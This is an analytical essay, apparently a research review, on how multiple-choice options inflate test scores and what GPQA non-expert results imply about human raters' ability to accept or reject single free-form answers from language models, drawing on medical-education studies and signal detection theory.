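Clues left by careless writing raise a non-expert's score if they have any consistent effect, and that gain disappears when the rater sees only one answer. A wrong option that is the longest can mislead someone who looks for such clues, but writers leave more clues to right answers than to wrong ones. The gain is probably small on GPQA, given its designers' precautions. A rater who also favored long, specific and carefully qualified answers when judging free-form responses could even do worse than one without that habit, since a language model can write wrong answers with all of these features.

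Answer options also raise multiple-choice scores by giving raters terms to search for. Raters who see only one answer lose the terms from the other options, which mainly makes them less accurate on wrong answers. They can search for a right answer and may find a page that confirms it, but when the answer is wrong, nothing points them to the right one.

The effect of fixing the form and precision depends on the distractors. If the options leave out the result of a common mistake, as in the entropy question, people who make that mistake can tell they went wrong, which raises their scores. If the options include that result, as the enzyme question includes 8 nM, scores can fall below the guessing floor. Skilled question writers include such results on purpose. A rater who has made the same mistake would probably accept only the answer that repeats it.

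The options probably helped GPQA's non-experts more than they hurt them, so their 34% accuracy probably overstates how often they could have found the answer from the question alone. This also strengthens the case that they lacked the relevant knowledge, since they missed two-thirds of the questions even with four candidate answers to look up.

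## The same questions with and without options in human examinations

Medical schools have tested how much options help by asking students the same question with and without them. In the version without options, called a very short answer question, the student types a few words, such as a diagnosis or the next test to order. The researchers mostly wanted to know whether multiple-choice scores overstate the ability of future doctors, who will have no list of options when they see a patient.

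### Scores with and without options

Sam, Hameed and colleagues (2016), in *Validity of very short answer versus single best answer questions*, gave 15 clinical questions to 266 students at Imperial College London. The students typed their answers first, then saw the same questions with options and could not go back. On every question, more students were right when they had options. When asked about a patient with suspected diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids called ketones, 42 students typed that they would test for ketones, and another 165 picked that test from the list. An examiner who saw only the multiple-choice result would conclude that 78% of the class knew what to do, although only 16% had thought of it unprompted.

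Some of that gain could come from reading the question twice. Van Wijk, Janse and colleagues (2023), in *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions*, rechecked the earlier findings with 375 students in Leiden and randomly varied which format came first. On the first format each student saw, first-years scored 71% with options and 57% without, and second-years scored 70% and 52%. Comparing scores with options gives a rough estimate of the effect of the second reading. In one course, students who had already typed their answers scored about 4 points higher than those who began with the options, and in the other they scored 2 or 3 points higher. Studies that always put the typed version first therefore probably overstate the gap slightly.

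*An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions on a high-stakes test* (Mee, Pandian and colleagues, 2023) compared 100 questions from the American medical licensing exam with and without their options. The two versions were randomly assigned to students sitting an internal medicine exam that usually counted towards their grades, and no student saw both versions of a question. Three physicians then judged 29 of the questions too ambiguous to mark without options. For example, "What is the best next step in diagnosis?" can have many defensible answers unless the options limit it to five laboratory tests. On the remaining 71 questions, students averaged 80% with options and 65% without.

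Two other studies found gaps of similar size. In *Comparative analysis of short answer questions and multiple-choice questions in formative assessment*, Ammar, El Naggar and colleagues (2026) gave 178 Egyptian first-year students 20 matched parasitology questions, always with the typed version first. In *Do different response formats affect how test takers approach a clinical reasoning*, Schauber, Hautz and colleagues (2021) had 54 students in Berlin diagnose simulated patients, half of them with a list of 20 diagnoses.

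| Study | With options | Without options | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Wijk and colleagues, first-year course | 71% | 57% | 14 |
| Van Wijk and colleagues, second-year course | 70% | 52% | 18 |
| Mee and colleagues | 80% | 65% | 15 |
| Ammar and colleagues | 67.5% | 55.5% | 12 |
| Schauber and colleagues | 66% | 53% | 13 |

*Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education*, a meta-analysis by Sher, Arshad and colleagues (2026), pooled scores from six groups of students in three studies. Scores were 0.52 standard deviations higher with options, but the confidence interval included zero. Unlike the other two, one study found higher scores on typed answers, which its investigators had marked by hand. Without that study, the difference rose to 0.86 standard deviations and the results of the remaining groups were closely similar. The review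 rates this result as highly certain, but the five remaining groups come from just two studies, one of them the Leiden study, so their agreement adds little to the evidence above.

Blind guessing explains very little of the gap in the American experiment. Mee and colleagues note that blind guessers should spread evenly over the options, so the share of students choosing the least popular distractor estimates how many guessed any one option. That share averaged 1%. Luck would then account for about one point of the 15-point gap, and the rest must come from recognising the right answer or eliminating wrong ones. The correction for guessing can't remove this help. If the questions had five options, it would lower the score from 80% to 75%, still ten points above what students scored without options.

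The gap between scores with and without options can be proportionally much larger when scores are low. Procop, McCarthy and colleagues (2026), in *A comparison of free-response and multiple-choice questions*, tried four simple recall questions on the exams that certify American pathologists. On three of them, about 90% of candidates were right with options and 65–79% without. The fourth question was what laboratories use probit analysis, a statistical technique, to determine when they check a new test. The answer is the limit of detection, the smallest amount that the test can reliably find. With five options, 28.6% of the 276 candidates got it right, when guessing would give 20%, compared with 3.3% without options.

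The non-experts' 34% on GPQA is also nine points above its guessing floor. Correcting for guessing gives similar estimates, 11% for the pathologists and 12% for the non-experts, and the pathologists' estimate was more than three times too high. The pathologists' result comes from only one question, and unlike the non-experts, they did not have half an hour to search the web. But it shows that people can score a little above the floor with almost no ability to produce the answer.

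### Positive and negative cueing

An average gap is the net of two opposite effects. On a given question, some people are right only with the options, which testing researchers call positive cueing, and others are right only without them, which is called negative cueing. To separate the two, a researcher needs the same person's answers to both versions of each question. The table shows a hypothetical student who answers 100 questions both ways, with numbers roughly matching the results of the Leiden first-years who typed their answers first.

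| | Right without options | Wrong without options |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with options** | 53 | 22 (positive cueing) |
| **Wrong with options** | 4 (negative cueing) | 21 |

This student scores 75% with options and 57% without. The 18-point gap is the 22 questions gained with options minus the 4 lost, so a small gap could also come from large gains and losses that nearly cancel.

Researchers report positive cueing in two ways that are easy to confuse. Van Wijk and colleagues count it as a share of all questions, which gives 22% for the student in the table. *Comparing single-best-answer and very-short-answer questions* (2019), a study of 1,417 students at 20 British medical schools, counts it as a share of the answers that were wrong without options, which gives the same student 22 out of 43, or 51%. The British students averaged 42.7% by this second measure, compared with the 20% expected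 from guessing among five options. They scored 21 points higher with options than without.

Positive cueing in this sense includes lucky guesses. If the questions in the table had four options, blind guessing would turn about 11 of the 43 wrong answers into right ones, half of the 22 that became right. Van Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they could not distinguish lucky guesses from answers prompted by the options.

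The order of the formats also matters, because people remember the options. First-year students at Leiden who saw the options first later typed the right answer 72% of the time, compared with 57% for those who typed first. The median rate of positive cueing was 4% in the group that saw the options first and 20% in the other group. A researcher who showed the options first would conclude that they hardly help, when they had helped with both versions.

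Negative cueing is less common. Among the Leiden students who typed first, the median rate was about 4% of questions in both courses. In the American experiment, 13 of the 71 questions were easier without options, but only roughly 176 students answered each version, so chance could account for some of these. The usual explanation is that people choose an attractive distractor over the correct answer they would have given unaided. Mee and colleagues found no significant difference between those 13 questions and the others in the share of students who chose the most popular distractor.

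An attractive distractor may more often be chosen by people who would have been wrong anyway, such as those who work out 8 nM in the invented enzyme question. It keeps their scores down by removing a chance of positive cueing. Some of the American results fit this account. Four questions became very hard without options, and on three of them many of the wrong typed answers were variations on the distractors. GPQA's writers also looked for plausible wrong answers, so the options may have helped its non-experts less than they helped the pathologists.

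### How the thinking changes

Psychologists who study diagnosis distinguish forward from backward reasoning. In forward reasoning, a person works from the facts of the case to an answer and then looks for it in the list of options. In backward reasoning, the person starts from the options and asks which could fit. On the enzyme question, calculating 28 nM and finding it among the options is forward reasoning. Noticing that two options exceed 20 nM and wondering why is backward reasoning, which is impossible without the list.

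Klutmann, Dietzsch and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing cognitive processes in medical education*, asked 210 German students in a family medicine exam to write down how they reached their answers to several multiple-choice questions. Six coders classified the explanations. They counted it as forward reasoning when one student justified fasting for a patient with appendicitis by the need to operate quickly, and as backward reasoning when another wrote that none of the other options would have been appropriate. Forward reasoning was more common, and backward reasoning made up at most a third of the reasoned answers to any question. Stronger students were more likely to use each kind, while weaker students more often gave explanations that showed no clinical reasoning.

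The result counts against the idea that people answer multiple-choice questions mainly by working through the options. However, these students had just finished a course on the material and averaged 80% or more on the exam. A non-expert who lacks the knowledge to reason forward would presumably rely on the options much more. The coders also counted plain recall of a fact as forward reasoning, and students may have made their thinking sound more respectable than it was. Since every student had options, the study can't show how they would have reasoned without them.

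Schauber and colleagues compared diagnosis with and without a list of options. Their students examined six simulated patients who were short of breath, choosing from 30 tests such as chest X-rays and recordings of heart sounds. Once they stopped testing, they could not go back. Half then typed a diagnosis, and half picked one from an alphabetical list of 20 that was the same for every patient. The odds of a correct diagnosis were about twice as high with the list, although blind guessing from 20 options succeeds only 5% of the time. The list made no difference for pneumonia, which more than 90% of both groups diagnosed correctly. For an unstable rapid heart rhythm, 44% were right with the list and 23% without.

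The students also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. Test scores correlated at 0.70 with diagnostic accuracy among students who had the list, and at −0.07 among those who did not. Schauber and colleagues suggest that having the list helps people who can hold back their first idea and reconsider it.

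With 27 students in each group, the exact correlations are unreliable, and the paper's confidence interval for the second one, −0.05 to 0.34, doesn't contain the estimate. But if the difference is real, a multiple-choice score partly measures how well a person uses alternatives to question a first impression. A rater who sees only one answer has no alternatives to use this way.

### Rank and level

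Reviewing the same kind of evidence, Hift (2014), in *Should essays and other “open-ended”-type questions retain a place*, argues that multiple-choice and open-ended questions measure essentially the same ability, at least in mathematics, the sciences and medicine. He suggests that medical schools consider dropping open-ended questions from their final exams, because these cost more to mark and give less consistent results. In his view, what people have to think about to answer a question matters more than whether it offers options. One of his multiple-choice examples describes a woman with signs of HIV infection and a dangerously low platelet count. Every option is a real treatment for something such a patient might have, so a student has to work out what is wrong with her to choose well.

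Hift's main statistical evidence is a meta-analysis by Michael Rodriguez, in which scores in the two formats correlated at 0.92 when the questions were identical apart from the options and at 0.85 when they were not. Hift also cites studies that tested whether one underlying ability could explain both sets of scores. In one, the formats correlated at 0.94 in algebra and biology but only 0.74 in English.

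Breuer, Scherndl and Ortner (2023), in *Effects of response format on achievement and aptitude assessment results*, combined 102 studies from many subjects and found a lower correlation, 0.67. They give the same figure for Rodriguez's data before correction, so the difference probably comes from adjusting for measurement error. Two imperfect tests of the same ability can't correlate perfectly, and researchers often divide the observed correlation by

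√(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2),

where reliability is the consistency of a test's scores, from 0 to 1. If both tests had a reliability of 0.75, an observed correlation of 0.67 would become 0.89. The corrected figure describes the abilities behind the scores, and the uncorrected one shows how well one actual score predicts another.

Typed answers are at least as reliable as multiple-choice ones in most of these medical studies. In Leiden, reliability was 0.74 without options and 0.57 with them in the first-year course, and 0.87 without and 0.83 with them in the second-year course. Ammar and colleagues found 0.83 without options and 0.85 with them. The review by Sher and colleagues appears to have swapped its pooled results for reliability with those for how well single questions separate strong students from weak ones, so these figures are hard to use. *Identifying academic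 success and underperformance* (van Wijk, van Blankenstein and colleagues, 2026), a later Leiden study of 902 students, found that typed answers were also more closely related to students' overall grades than multiple-choice answers were, although the two formats covered different questions.

But even a perfect correlation would show only that both formats put people in the same order. If every student scored exactly 15 points lower without the options, the correlation would be 1, but the multiple-choice score would still overstate what each student could produce. Breuer and colleagues found that, alongside the correlation of 0.67, scores were 0.65 standard deviations higher with options, or 0.52 when the questions were otherwise identical. Hift's conclusion about rank is therefore compatible with Sam and colleagues' conclusion about the level of scores.

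In the Egyptian exam, which had a pass mark of 50%, 103 students passed both versions and 18 failed both. Another 38 passed only with options, and 19 passed only without them. Twice as many passed only with options because scores were generally lower without them. The 19 who did better on the harder version show that students' ranking also changed. The published averages and test statistics imply a correlation of about 0.58 between students' two scores.

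Whether the order or the level of the scores matters depends on how a developer uses them. A developer hiring the ten most knowledgeable of fifty applicants as raters needs only the order, and a long enough multiple-choice test would serve well. The order is less dependable when the applicants are all non-experts with scores in the thirties. The students in these studies ranged from very weak to excellent, and correlations shrink when people differ less. A claim about how many of a model's answers non-experts could judge correctly depends on the level of the scores, which a correlation doesn't measure.

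The gap between scores with and without options also varies too much to correct for by subtracting a fixed number of points. Average gaps in the medical studies range from 12 to 21 points, but gaps on single questions range from below zero to 62 points (the ketone test). Questions that are hard in one format tend to be hard in the other, with correlations of 0.64 in the American experiment and 0.71 in the Egyptian one, but that still leaves a lot of variation between questions. Subtracting 15 points from the GPQA non-experts' 34% would be little better than a guess.

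### Producing an answer and judging one

All of these experiments measure whether people can produce an answer, whereas a rater judges an answer that a model has already written. In that respect a rater is like a student who is given options. The 165 Imperial students who recognised the ketone test might well have approved it if a model had recommended it, so their typed answers could understate how well they would rate answers. But they might also have approved a different test that sounded just as sensible. Picking ketones from a list shows that they preferred that test to the alternatives, but it doesn't show whether they would have rejected one of those alternatives if they had seen it alone.

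None of these studies asked students to judge someone else's typed answer; only the graders did that. In the American experiment, four nurse practitioners and physician assistants marked the typed answers, and pairs of them agreed on 98% of responses on average. They used marking guides that physicians had written for each question. A rater facing a question beyond their own knowledge would not have such a guide.

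## Choosing among four options and accepting or rejecting one answer

Chandak and colleagues distinguish three tasks that a test of knowledge might involve. Choosing means picking the right answer from a list that includes it. Verifying means accepting or rejecting a single answer. Producing means writing a right answer from the question alone.

### Why a perfect chooser may be unable to verify

In an appendix, Chandak and colleagues argue that verifying is strictly harder than choosing. A perfect verifier who sees the four options one at a time will accept exactly one of them, and so can always choose correctly. But someone who always chooses correctly may not be able to verify, because choosing relies on a guarantee that one option is right. Someone who always picks 28 nM on the invented enzyme question might do so by ruling out 2, 8 and 22 nM. If the options were 2, 8, 22 and 24 nM, the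 same method would lead them to pick 24 nM, which is wrong.

A rater can't reliably verify an answer of 8 nM by inventing three other values and choosing among the four. This method works only if one of the four is right, and a rater who could ensure that would already know the answer.

Vision researchers have faced the same problem. Sridharan, Steinmetz and colleagues (2013), in *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects*, describe experiments in which a subject reports which of two places on a screen showed a stimulus. A subject who sees well on the left and nothing on the right can score perfectly by answering "right" whenever the left side looks empty. Experimenters add catch trials to expose this strategy. In these trials no stimulus appears, and the correct response is to report that there was none. The equivalent for raters would be a question whose options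 are all wrong and which lets them reject every option.

Whether it is harder to produce an answer or to verify one depends on how many answers are right. If only one is right, anyone who can produce it can verify other people's answers by comparison, as the judge in *Competence, Not Accuracy* does. A perfect verifier might still have to test one candidate after another to find the right answer. When many answers are right, producing one can be easier than verifying one. For example, anyone can draw two different networks by giving one an extra link, but it can be hard to tell whether two large networks someone else drew are the same network in different layouts. Likewise, a scientist who can write one sound research plan may still misjudge an unfamiliar one.

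The argument ranks the tasks only for people who perform them perfectly. It can't be used to work out what share of wrong answers a person would accept if they choose the right option 34% of the time. An imperfect verifier might also accept two of the four options, or none, and would then need a way to decide which was most convincing.

### Judging each option separately

Chandak and colleagues compared the tasks by testing Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. They asked each question without options and checked the answers with software, to measure whether the model could produce correct answers itself. They also asked the questions in multiple-choice form. In a third form, they showed the model each option separately and asked whether it was right, giving credit only if the model accepted the right option and rejected all the wrong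 ones.

They measured how well each format agreed with the true results using Scott's π, which is

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the share of questions on which the two agree and Pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each gives credit. Full agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Raw agreement would be misleading here. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, a grader who marks everything right agrees with the truth 70% of the time, but has a π of about −0.18.

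Multiple choice had a π of only 0.26, and 85% of its errors credited the model with questions it couldn't answer unaided. Separate verdicts did better, with a π of 0.43. They credited the model with about 50% of questions, close to the 52% or so it could answer unaided, but often not the same questions. With both averages this close to half, a π of 0.43 means that the verdicts matched the model's unaided results on about 72% of questions, compared with 50% by chance.

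Larger models showed a similar pattern. Choosing was much easier than the other two tasks, and scores for verifying and producing were close, though smaller models were worse at verifying. Verifying is hard partly because the scoring is all-or-nothing. Someone who gets 75% of individual verdicts right, with independent errors, will get all four right on only 32% of questions.

*Multiple–True–False Questions Reveal the Limits of the Multiple–Choice Format* describes an experiment in which 194 students in an introductory biology course took a similar test. Each of the 36 questions had one true statement and three false ones. The students picked the true statement on half of the questions and marked every statement true or false on the other half. Other true–false questions on the exams had two or three true statements, so students couldn't assume that only one was true. Brassil and Couch (2019)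 later analysed the experiment further in *Multiple-true-false questions reveal more thoroughly the complexity of student thinking*.

In *Supporting comprehension* (Hildenbrand and Wiley, 2025), students picked the true statement 67% of the time overall but judged all four statements correctly only 36% of the time. Nearly half of those who chose correctly would probably have accepted at least one false statement too.

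The difference need not mean that all those students held false beliefs. Someone guessing blindly accepts half of all statements but picks any given option only a quarter of the time, and people tend to answer "true" more often than "false". Brassil and Couch therefore fitted a statistical model that allowed for partial knowledge and for a tendency to mark two statements true. With this model, they could predict which options students would choose from their separate verdicts, but could not predict the verdicts from the choices. Chandak and colleagues derived the same asymmetry for perfect performers. However, the students saw all four statements together and could compare them, which a rater with one answer can't do.

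### Sensitivity and the acceptance threshold

Signal detection theory offers a way to get from raters' choices among four options to their decisions to accept or reject a single answer. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) describes a judgement as a comparison between uncertain evidence and a cutoff. For a rater, the evidence is how convincing an answer seems. Right answers seem more convincing on average, but some wrong ones seem very convincing and some right ones don't. The rater accepts an answer if it seems convincing enough to pass the cutoff.

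In the simplest version, how convincing wrong answers seem to a rater follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. Right answers follow the same curve shifted upwards by d′ standard deviations, where d′ is the rater's sensitivity. Right and wrong answers seem equally convincing when d′ is 0, and the curves overlap much less when it is 2.

Two observable rates are enough to calculate both sensitivity and threshold. The hit rate, H, is the share of right answers that the rater accepts, and the false acceptance rate, F, is the share of wrong answers that the rater accepts. The formulas are

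d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Here c is the position of the threshold, not the guessing parameter from item response theory. A neutral threshold, halfway between the two curves, has a c of 0. A lenient rater has a negative c and a strict one has a positive c.

Wixted illustrates the difference with two people trying to recognise faces they saw earlier. One recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old ones. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but mistakes 50% of the new ones for old ones. Their overall scores are 84% and 74%, yet both have a d′ of about 2.0. Their memories are equally good, but the second person says "old" more readily.

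Researchers have applied signal detection theory to judgements much closer to a rater's. DeCarlo (2019), in *An Item Response Model for True–False Exams Based on Signal Detection Theory*, treats an exam-taker as comparing a statement's plausibility with a threshold. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* applies the same idea to people deciding whether an argument is valid, and *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses it for language models deciding whether to act.

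Choosing among options doesn't require a threshold for accepting an answer. *On Joining a Signal Detection Choice Model with Response Time Models* (DeCarlo, 2021) presents a later model of multiple-choice exams, in which people choose whichever option seems most plausible, however weak it is. Wixted recommends forced choice between two items for researchers who want a simple measure of performance without dealing with thresholds. This favours multiple choice, which can compare what raters know even if some are more trusting than others. But raters who judge single answers need a threshold, and their multiple-choice scores don't show where it is.

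### Converting 34% into verdicts

Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, give the formula that connects sensitivity with choosing. For four options it is

P = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)³ dx,

where the integral runs over all values of x. Here x is how convincing the right option seems, and φ(x − d′) is the density of that value on the normal curve. Φ(x) is the probability that one distractor seems less convincing than x, and the cube covers all three distractors. If d′ is 0, the formula gives 25%, the guessing floor.

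No simple formula turns P back into d′, but Green and Dai provide an approximation, which for four options is

d′ ≈ 0.839 + 1.255 × z(P).

Non-experts scored 34% on GPQA, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.32, and experts scored 65%, which corresponds to about 1.32. A rater with a neutral threshold accepts a fraction Φ(d′/2) of right answers and rejects the same fraction of wrong ones. At that threshold, the non-experts would judge 56% of answers correctly and the experts 75%, compared with 50% by chance.

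The 56% doesn't depend much on signal detection theory. The correction for guessing implies that non-experts know 12% of the answers. If they judged those questions correctly and tossed a coin on the other 88%, they would also be right 56% of the time. The same calculation gives 77% for the experts.

When a rater compares a right answer with a wrong one, as can happen in preference training, the predicted accuracy is Φ(d′/√2), or 59% for non-experts and 82% for experts. Both groups do better than when judging single answers because they have two pieces of evidence and know that one answer is right.

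Verdicts on single answers also depend on the rater's threshold for accepting an answer. A non-expert with a d′ of 0.32 and a lenient threshold of −1 would accept 88% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. The table compares this rater with others, and its last two columns show the share of correct verdicts when 50% or 90% of the answers are right.

| Rater | d′ | c | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts (50% right) | Correct verdicts (90% right) |
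|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict non-expert | 0.32 | 1 | 20% | 12% | 54% | 27% |
| Neutral non-expert | 0.32 | 0 | 56% | 44% | 56% | 56% |
| Lenient non-expert | 0.32 | −1 | 88% | 80% | 54% | 81% |
| Neutral expert | 1.32 | 0 | 75% | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| Lenient expert | 1.32 | −1 | 95% | 63% | 66% | 89% |

All three non-experts would score 34% on the multiple-choice test, but their false acceptance rates range from 12% to 80%. The lenient expert accepts more wrong answers than the neutral non-expert, despite a much higher test score. So a developer who hired raters on test scores alone could end up with raters who accept more wrong answers.

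The biology experiment allows a rough check of the theory. A score of 67% on four options corresponds to a d′ of 1.39. A student with that sensitivity and a neutral threshold would judge all four statements correctly 33% of the time, and the best possible threshold would raise this to about 40%. The students actually did so 36% of the time. This is encouraging, but a single d′ doesn't account for variation among students and questions, and the students scored far above chance, while the GPQA non-experts scored near it.

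### How the share of right answers affects accuracy

Signal detection theory treats d′ and c as properties of the rater, but the share of correct verdicts also depends on which answers the rater sees. If a share r of the answers are right, it is

r × H + (1 − r) × (1 − F).

Lie-detection researchers have the same difficulty. *Deceptively simple* points out that a person who tends to believe everyone will appear good at spotting lies if most of the test messages are true.

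In the table, the lenient non-expert judges 54% of answers correctly when half of them are right, but 81% when 90% are right. That is better than the neutral expert's 75%, although the non-expert accepts 80% of wrong answers. The non-expert's approval adds almost no information, because about 91% of the answers this rater accepts are right, compared with 90% of all the answers. As models improve, raters like this one will score higher even if they get no better at judging answers.

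Aiming for the highest share of correct verdicts makes this worse. Sridharan and colleagues note that the best threshold for accuracy depends on how common each case is. In the equal-variance model it is

c = ln((1 − r)/r) / d′.

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right. The best threshold for a non-expert with a d′ of 0.32 is then about −1.27, which means accepting 92% of right answers and 87% of wrong ones. This makes 60.8% of verdicts correct, compared with 60% for accepting everything. If errors are rare enough, even experts do best by accepting most of them. When 90% of answers are right, an expert with a d′ of 1.32 does best by accepting 84% of wrong answers, which makes 90.7% of verdicts correct.

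That threshold is best only if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. If accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it might when the question concerns safety, a rater should be stricter, even if fewer of their verdicts are correct overall. Readers can't tell how strict raters were from overall accuracy alone. They can tell from the hit rate and false acceptance rate, which they can also use to calculate accuracy for any other share of right answers.

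### What the conversion assumes

The formula requires that right and wrong answers vary equally in how convincing they seem. Wixted notes that real data often don't meet this requirement. If right answers vary more, a rater finds some of them obviously correct and others no more convincing than a typical wrong answer. The extreme case is a rater who knows 12% of the answers and guesses the rest. With a very strict threshold, that rater could accept 12% of right answers and no wrong ones. The strict non-expert in the table has the same test score but accepts 12% of wrong answers. The two theories therefore make the same predictions for neutral raters but differ on how often strict raters accept wrong answers.

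Confidence ratings could help to decide between signal detection theory, which assumes that evidence is graded, and theories of all-or-nothing knowledge. Researchers can treat each confidence level as a separate threshold and plot the hit rate against the false acceptance rate at each one. The resulting graph, called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, is curved if the evidence is graded, but some all-or-nothing theories predict a straight line.

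The conversion also assumes that the options are independent and that the person has no bias towards any of them. R Documentation's *d' for m-alternative Forced-choice*, a manual page for software that performs the calculation, states these assumptions for the general case. A person who habitually picks option C when in doubt would seem less sensitive than they are.

Failures of independence could matter more. Some questions may make every answer sound convincing to an outsider, perhaps because all the options use the right technical terms, while others may make every answer sound odd. These differences between questions affect all four options equally, so they don't change which one seems best, but a rater who sees only one answer can't correct for them, so they add noise to the verdict. If they accounted for half the variance in how convincing answers seem, the d′ for single answers would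 be the multiple-choice d′ divided by √2. The neutral expert's share of correct verdicts would fall from 75% to 68%, and the non-expert's from 56% to about 54%.

### A test of the conversion in language models

In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether the two ways of measuring sensitivity agree in language models. Three small models answered 2,000 four-option trivia questions, and Cacioli converted their scores into d′ with the formula from Green and Dai. The models also answered trivia questions without options. For these, Cacioli measured how well the probability a model assigned to its own answer separated right answers from wrong ones, using a version of d′ that allows for unequal variance.

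| Model | Four-option score | d′ from choosing | Sensitivity from confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 97.5% | 3.31 | 1.39 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 94.5% | 2.85 | 1.97 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 80.4% | 1.91 | 1.45 |

Every model had a higher figure for choosing among four options than for accepting or rejecting one answer, and the two measures ranked the models differently. The model with the best four-option score had the lowest sensitivity when accepting or rejecting one answer, although its sensitivity was almost the same as the base model's, and the estimate for Mistral was unstable. When Cacioli compared five subject areas within each model, the two measures tended to rise and fall together, but with so few areas none of the correlations was significant.

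Scores near 100% prevented a firmer test. One more percentage point adds about 0.03 to d′ at 65% but about 0.25 at 97.5%, so small chance differences in scores produce large differences in measured sensitivity. Cacioli recommends using harder distractors to bring scores down to 70–85%. The models' task also differed from a rater's, since they assigned probabilities to their own answers and never had to accept or reject someone else's. The results confirmed that the equal-variance assumption can fail. By the usual estimate, the models' wrong answers varied only 0.52 to 0.84 times as much as their right ones, while the ratio is typically about 0.80 in studies of human recognition memory.

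In a further experiment, Cacioli compared the probabilities each model gave to the correct answer and to its own wrong answer. Sensitivity was about zero in most conditions. It rose to between 1.7 and 3.4 when randomly sampled wrong answers replaced the model's own. A neutral judge with those sensitivities would be right 80% to 96% of the time on the random errors, but only about half the time on the model's own. Cacioli's explanation is that a model generates answers to which it assigns high probability, so its mistakes tend to have high probability too.

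A human rater may share the misconception behind a model's error, as with the 8 nM in the enzyme question. The conversion from 34% assumes that a model's errors are as tempting as GPQA's distractors. Some may be cruder, which would make them easier to reject. But if non-experts found the model's errors a third of a standard deviation more convincing than the distractors, their sensitivity would fall from 0.32 to about zero, and they would accept right and wrong answers equally often. The same change would lower experts' sensitivity from 1.32 to about 1.0, and with a neutral threshold they would still judge 69% of answers correctly.

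## How a long explanation changes the judgement

Signal detection theory treats an answer as a single thing that seems more or less convincing. But a written answer of several paragraphs contains many claims, and a rater has to combine them into one verdict. Someone answering a multiple-choice question can avoid most of that work.

The free-form answer to the invented enzyme question contains about eight claims, from the competition for one binding site to the final figure of 8 nM. All of them are true if read as statements about free inhibitor, except the last, which gives 8 nM as the total. The rater first has to separate the claims and work out which ones the conclusion depends on. The check on the rate uses the same rate equation that produces the Cheng–Prusoff relation, so it comes out exactly whether or not 8 nM is the right total, even though it looks like independent support. The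 most important claim, that the total concentration of inhibitor nearly equals the free concentration, is missing from the text, and a rater has to notice this before checking it.

The question's author has done much of this work for a test-taker by separating the four numbers, which the test-taker can compare for hints about what is in dispute. A test-taker can also start with the option that is easiest to rule out, but a rater can't skip a hard claim if the conclusion depends on it.

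### The labour of checking each step

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how long specialists take to check solutions thoroughly. Three leading language models wrote step-by-step solutions to 80 problems from recent mathematical olympiads. Specialists, most of them with advanced degrees in mathematics, marked every step with the official solutions to hand, and reviewers checked the marks in three further rounds. Marking 1,860 steps in 200 solutions took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution and 16 minutes per step. GPQA's non-experts spent about half an hour on each question. A rater with half an hour could give about three minutes to each step of a solution this long, and would have no official solution to consult.

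The specialists counted a step as wrong if it lacked justification or built on an earlier mistake. By that standard, 58% of the steps were right, but one wrong step makes the whole solution wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but only 4 of its 72 solutions. Errors tended to begin a few steps in, so a rater who finds the opening lines sound has learned little about the rest.

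Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 AI models as verifiers, and the weaker ones accepted nearly every step. The averages published for GPT-4.1 imply that it accepted about 98% of the right steps and 86% of the wrong ones. Pandit and colleagues conclude that weak verifiers cannot catch errors, but on the equal-variance model these rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.0 and a threshold (c) of −1.6. This means that GPT-4.1 could tell right steps from wrong ones to some extent, but accepted almost anything. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold, it would have judged about 70% of each kind correctly.

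Longer reasoning helped the verifiers more than extra votes did. When gpt-oss-120B reasoned at length instead of briefly, its balanced score for right and wrong steps rose from 61 to 75. For a smaller model in the same family, a majority vote over up to 16 quick attempts made almost no difference. The experiment had no human verifiers, but if people behave the same way, a developer would gain more by giving one rater an afternoon than by collecting quick verdicts from a dozen.

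### Missing steps and lost threads

Readers miss gaps in an argument more often than they miss false statements. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture and description of a social situation, along with a language model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers had planted an error in some of the reasoning, and the rest was sound. Each person said whether the reasoning they read contained a factual or logical error.

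Participants reported an error in 69% of the texts with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound texts. Sensitivity (d′), which accounts for these false alarms, was about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for invented details and 0.75 for missing steps. Compared with a neutral tone, a confident tone, with words such as "definitely" and "obvious", cut the odds of reporting an error by almost 40%. It barely changed participants' agreement with the conclusion or their trust in the model.

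Moral questions seldom have a settled answer, so these rates may not hold for science. A non-expert would probably find omissions in a technical argument even harder to spot, because noticing one requires some idea of what should be there. Language models also have trouble spotting omissions. One verifier that Pandit and colleagues examined accepted a proof by cases that left out a case, although the human markers had noticed the omission.

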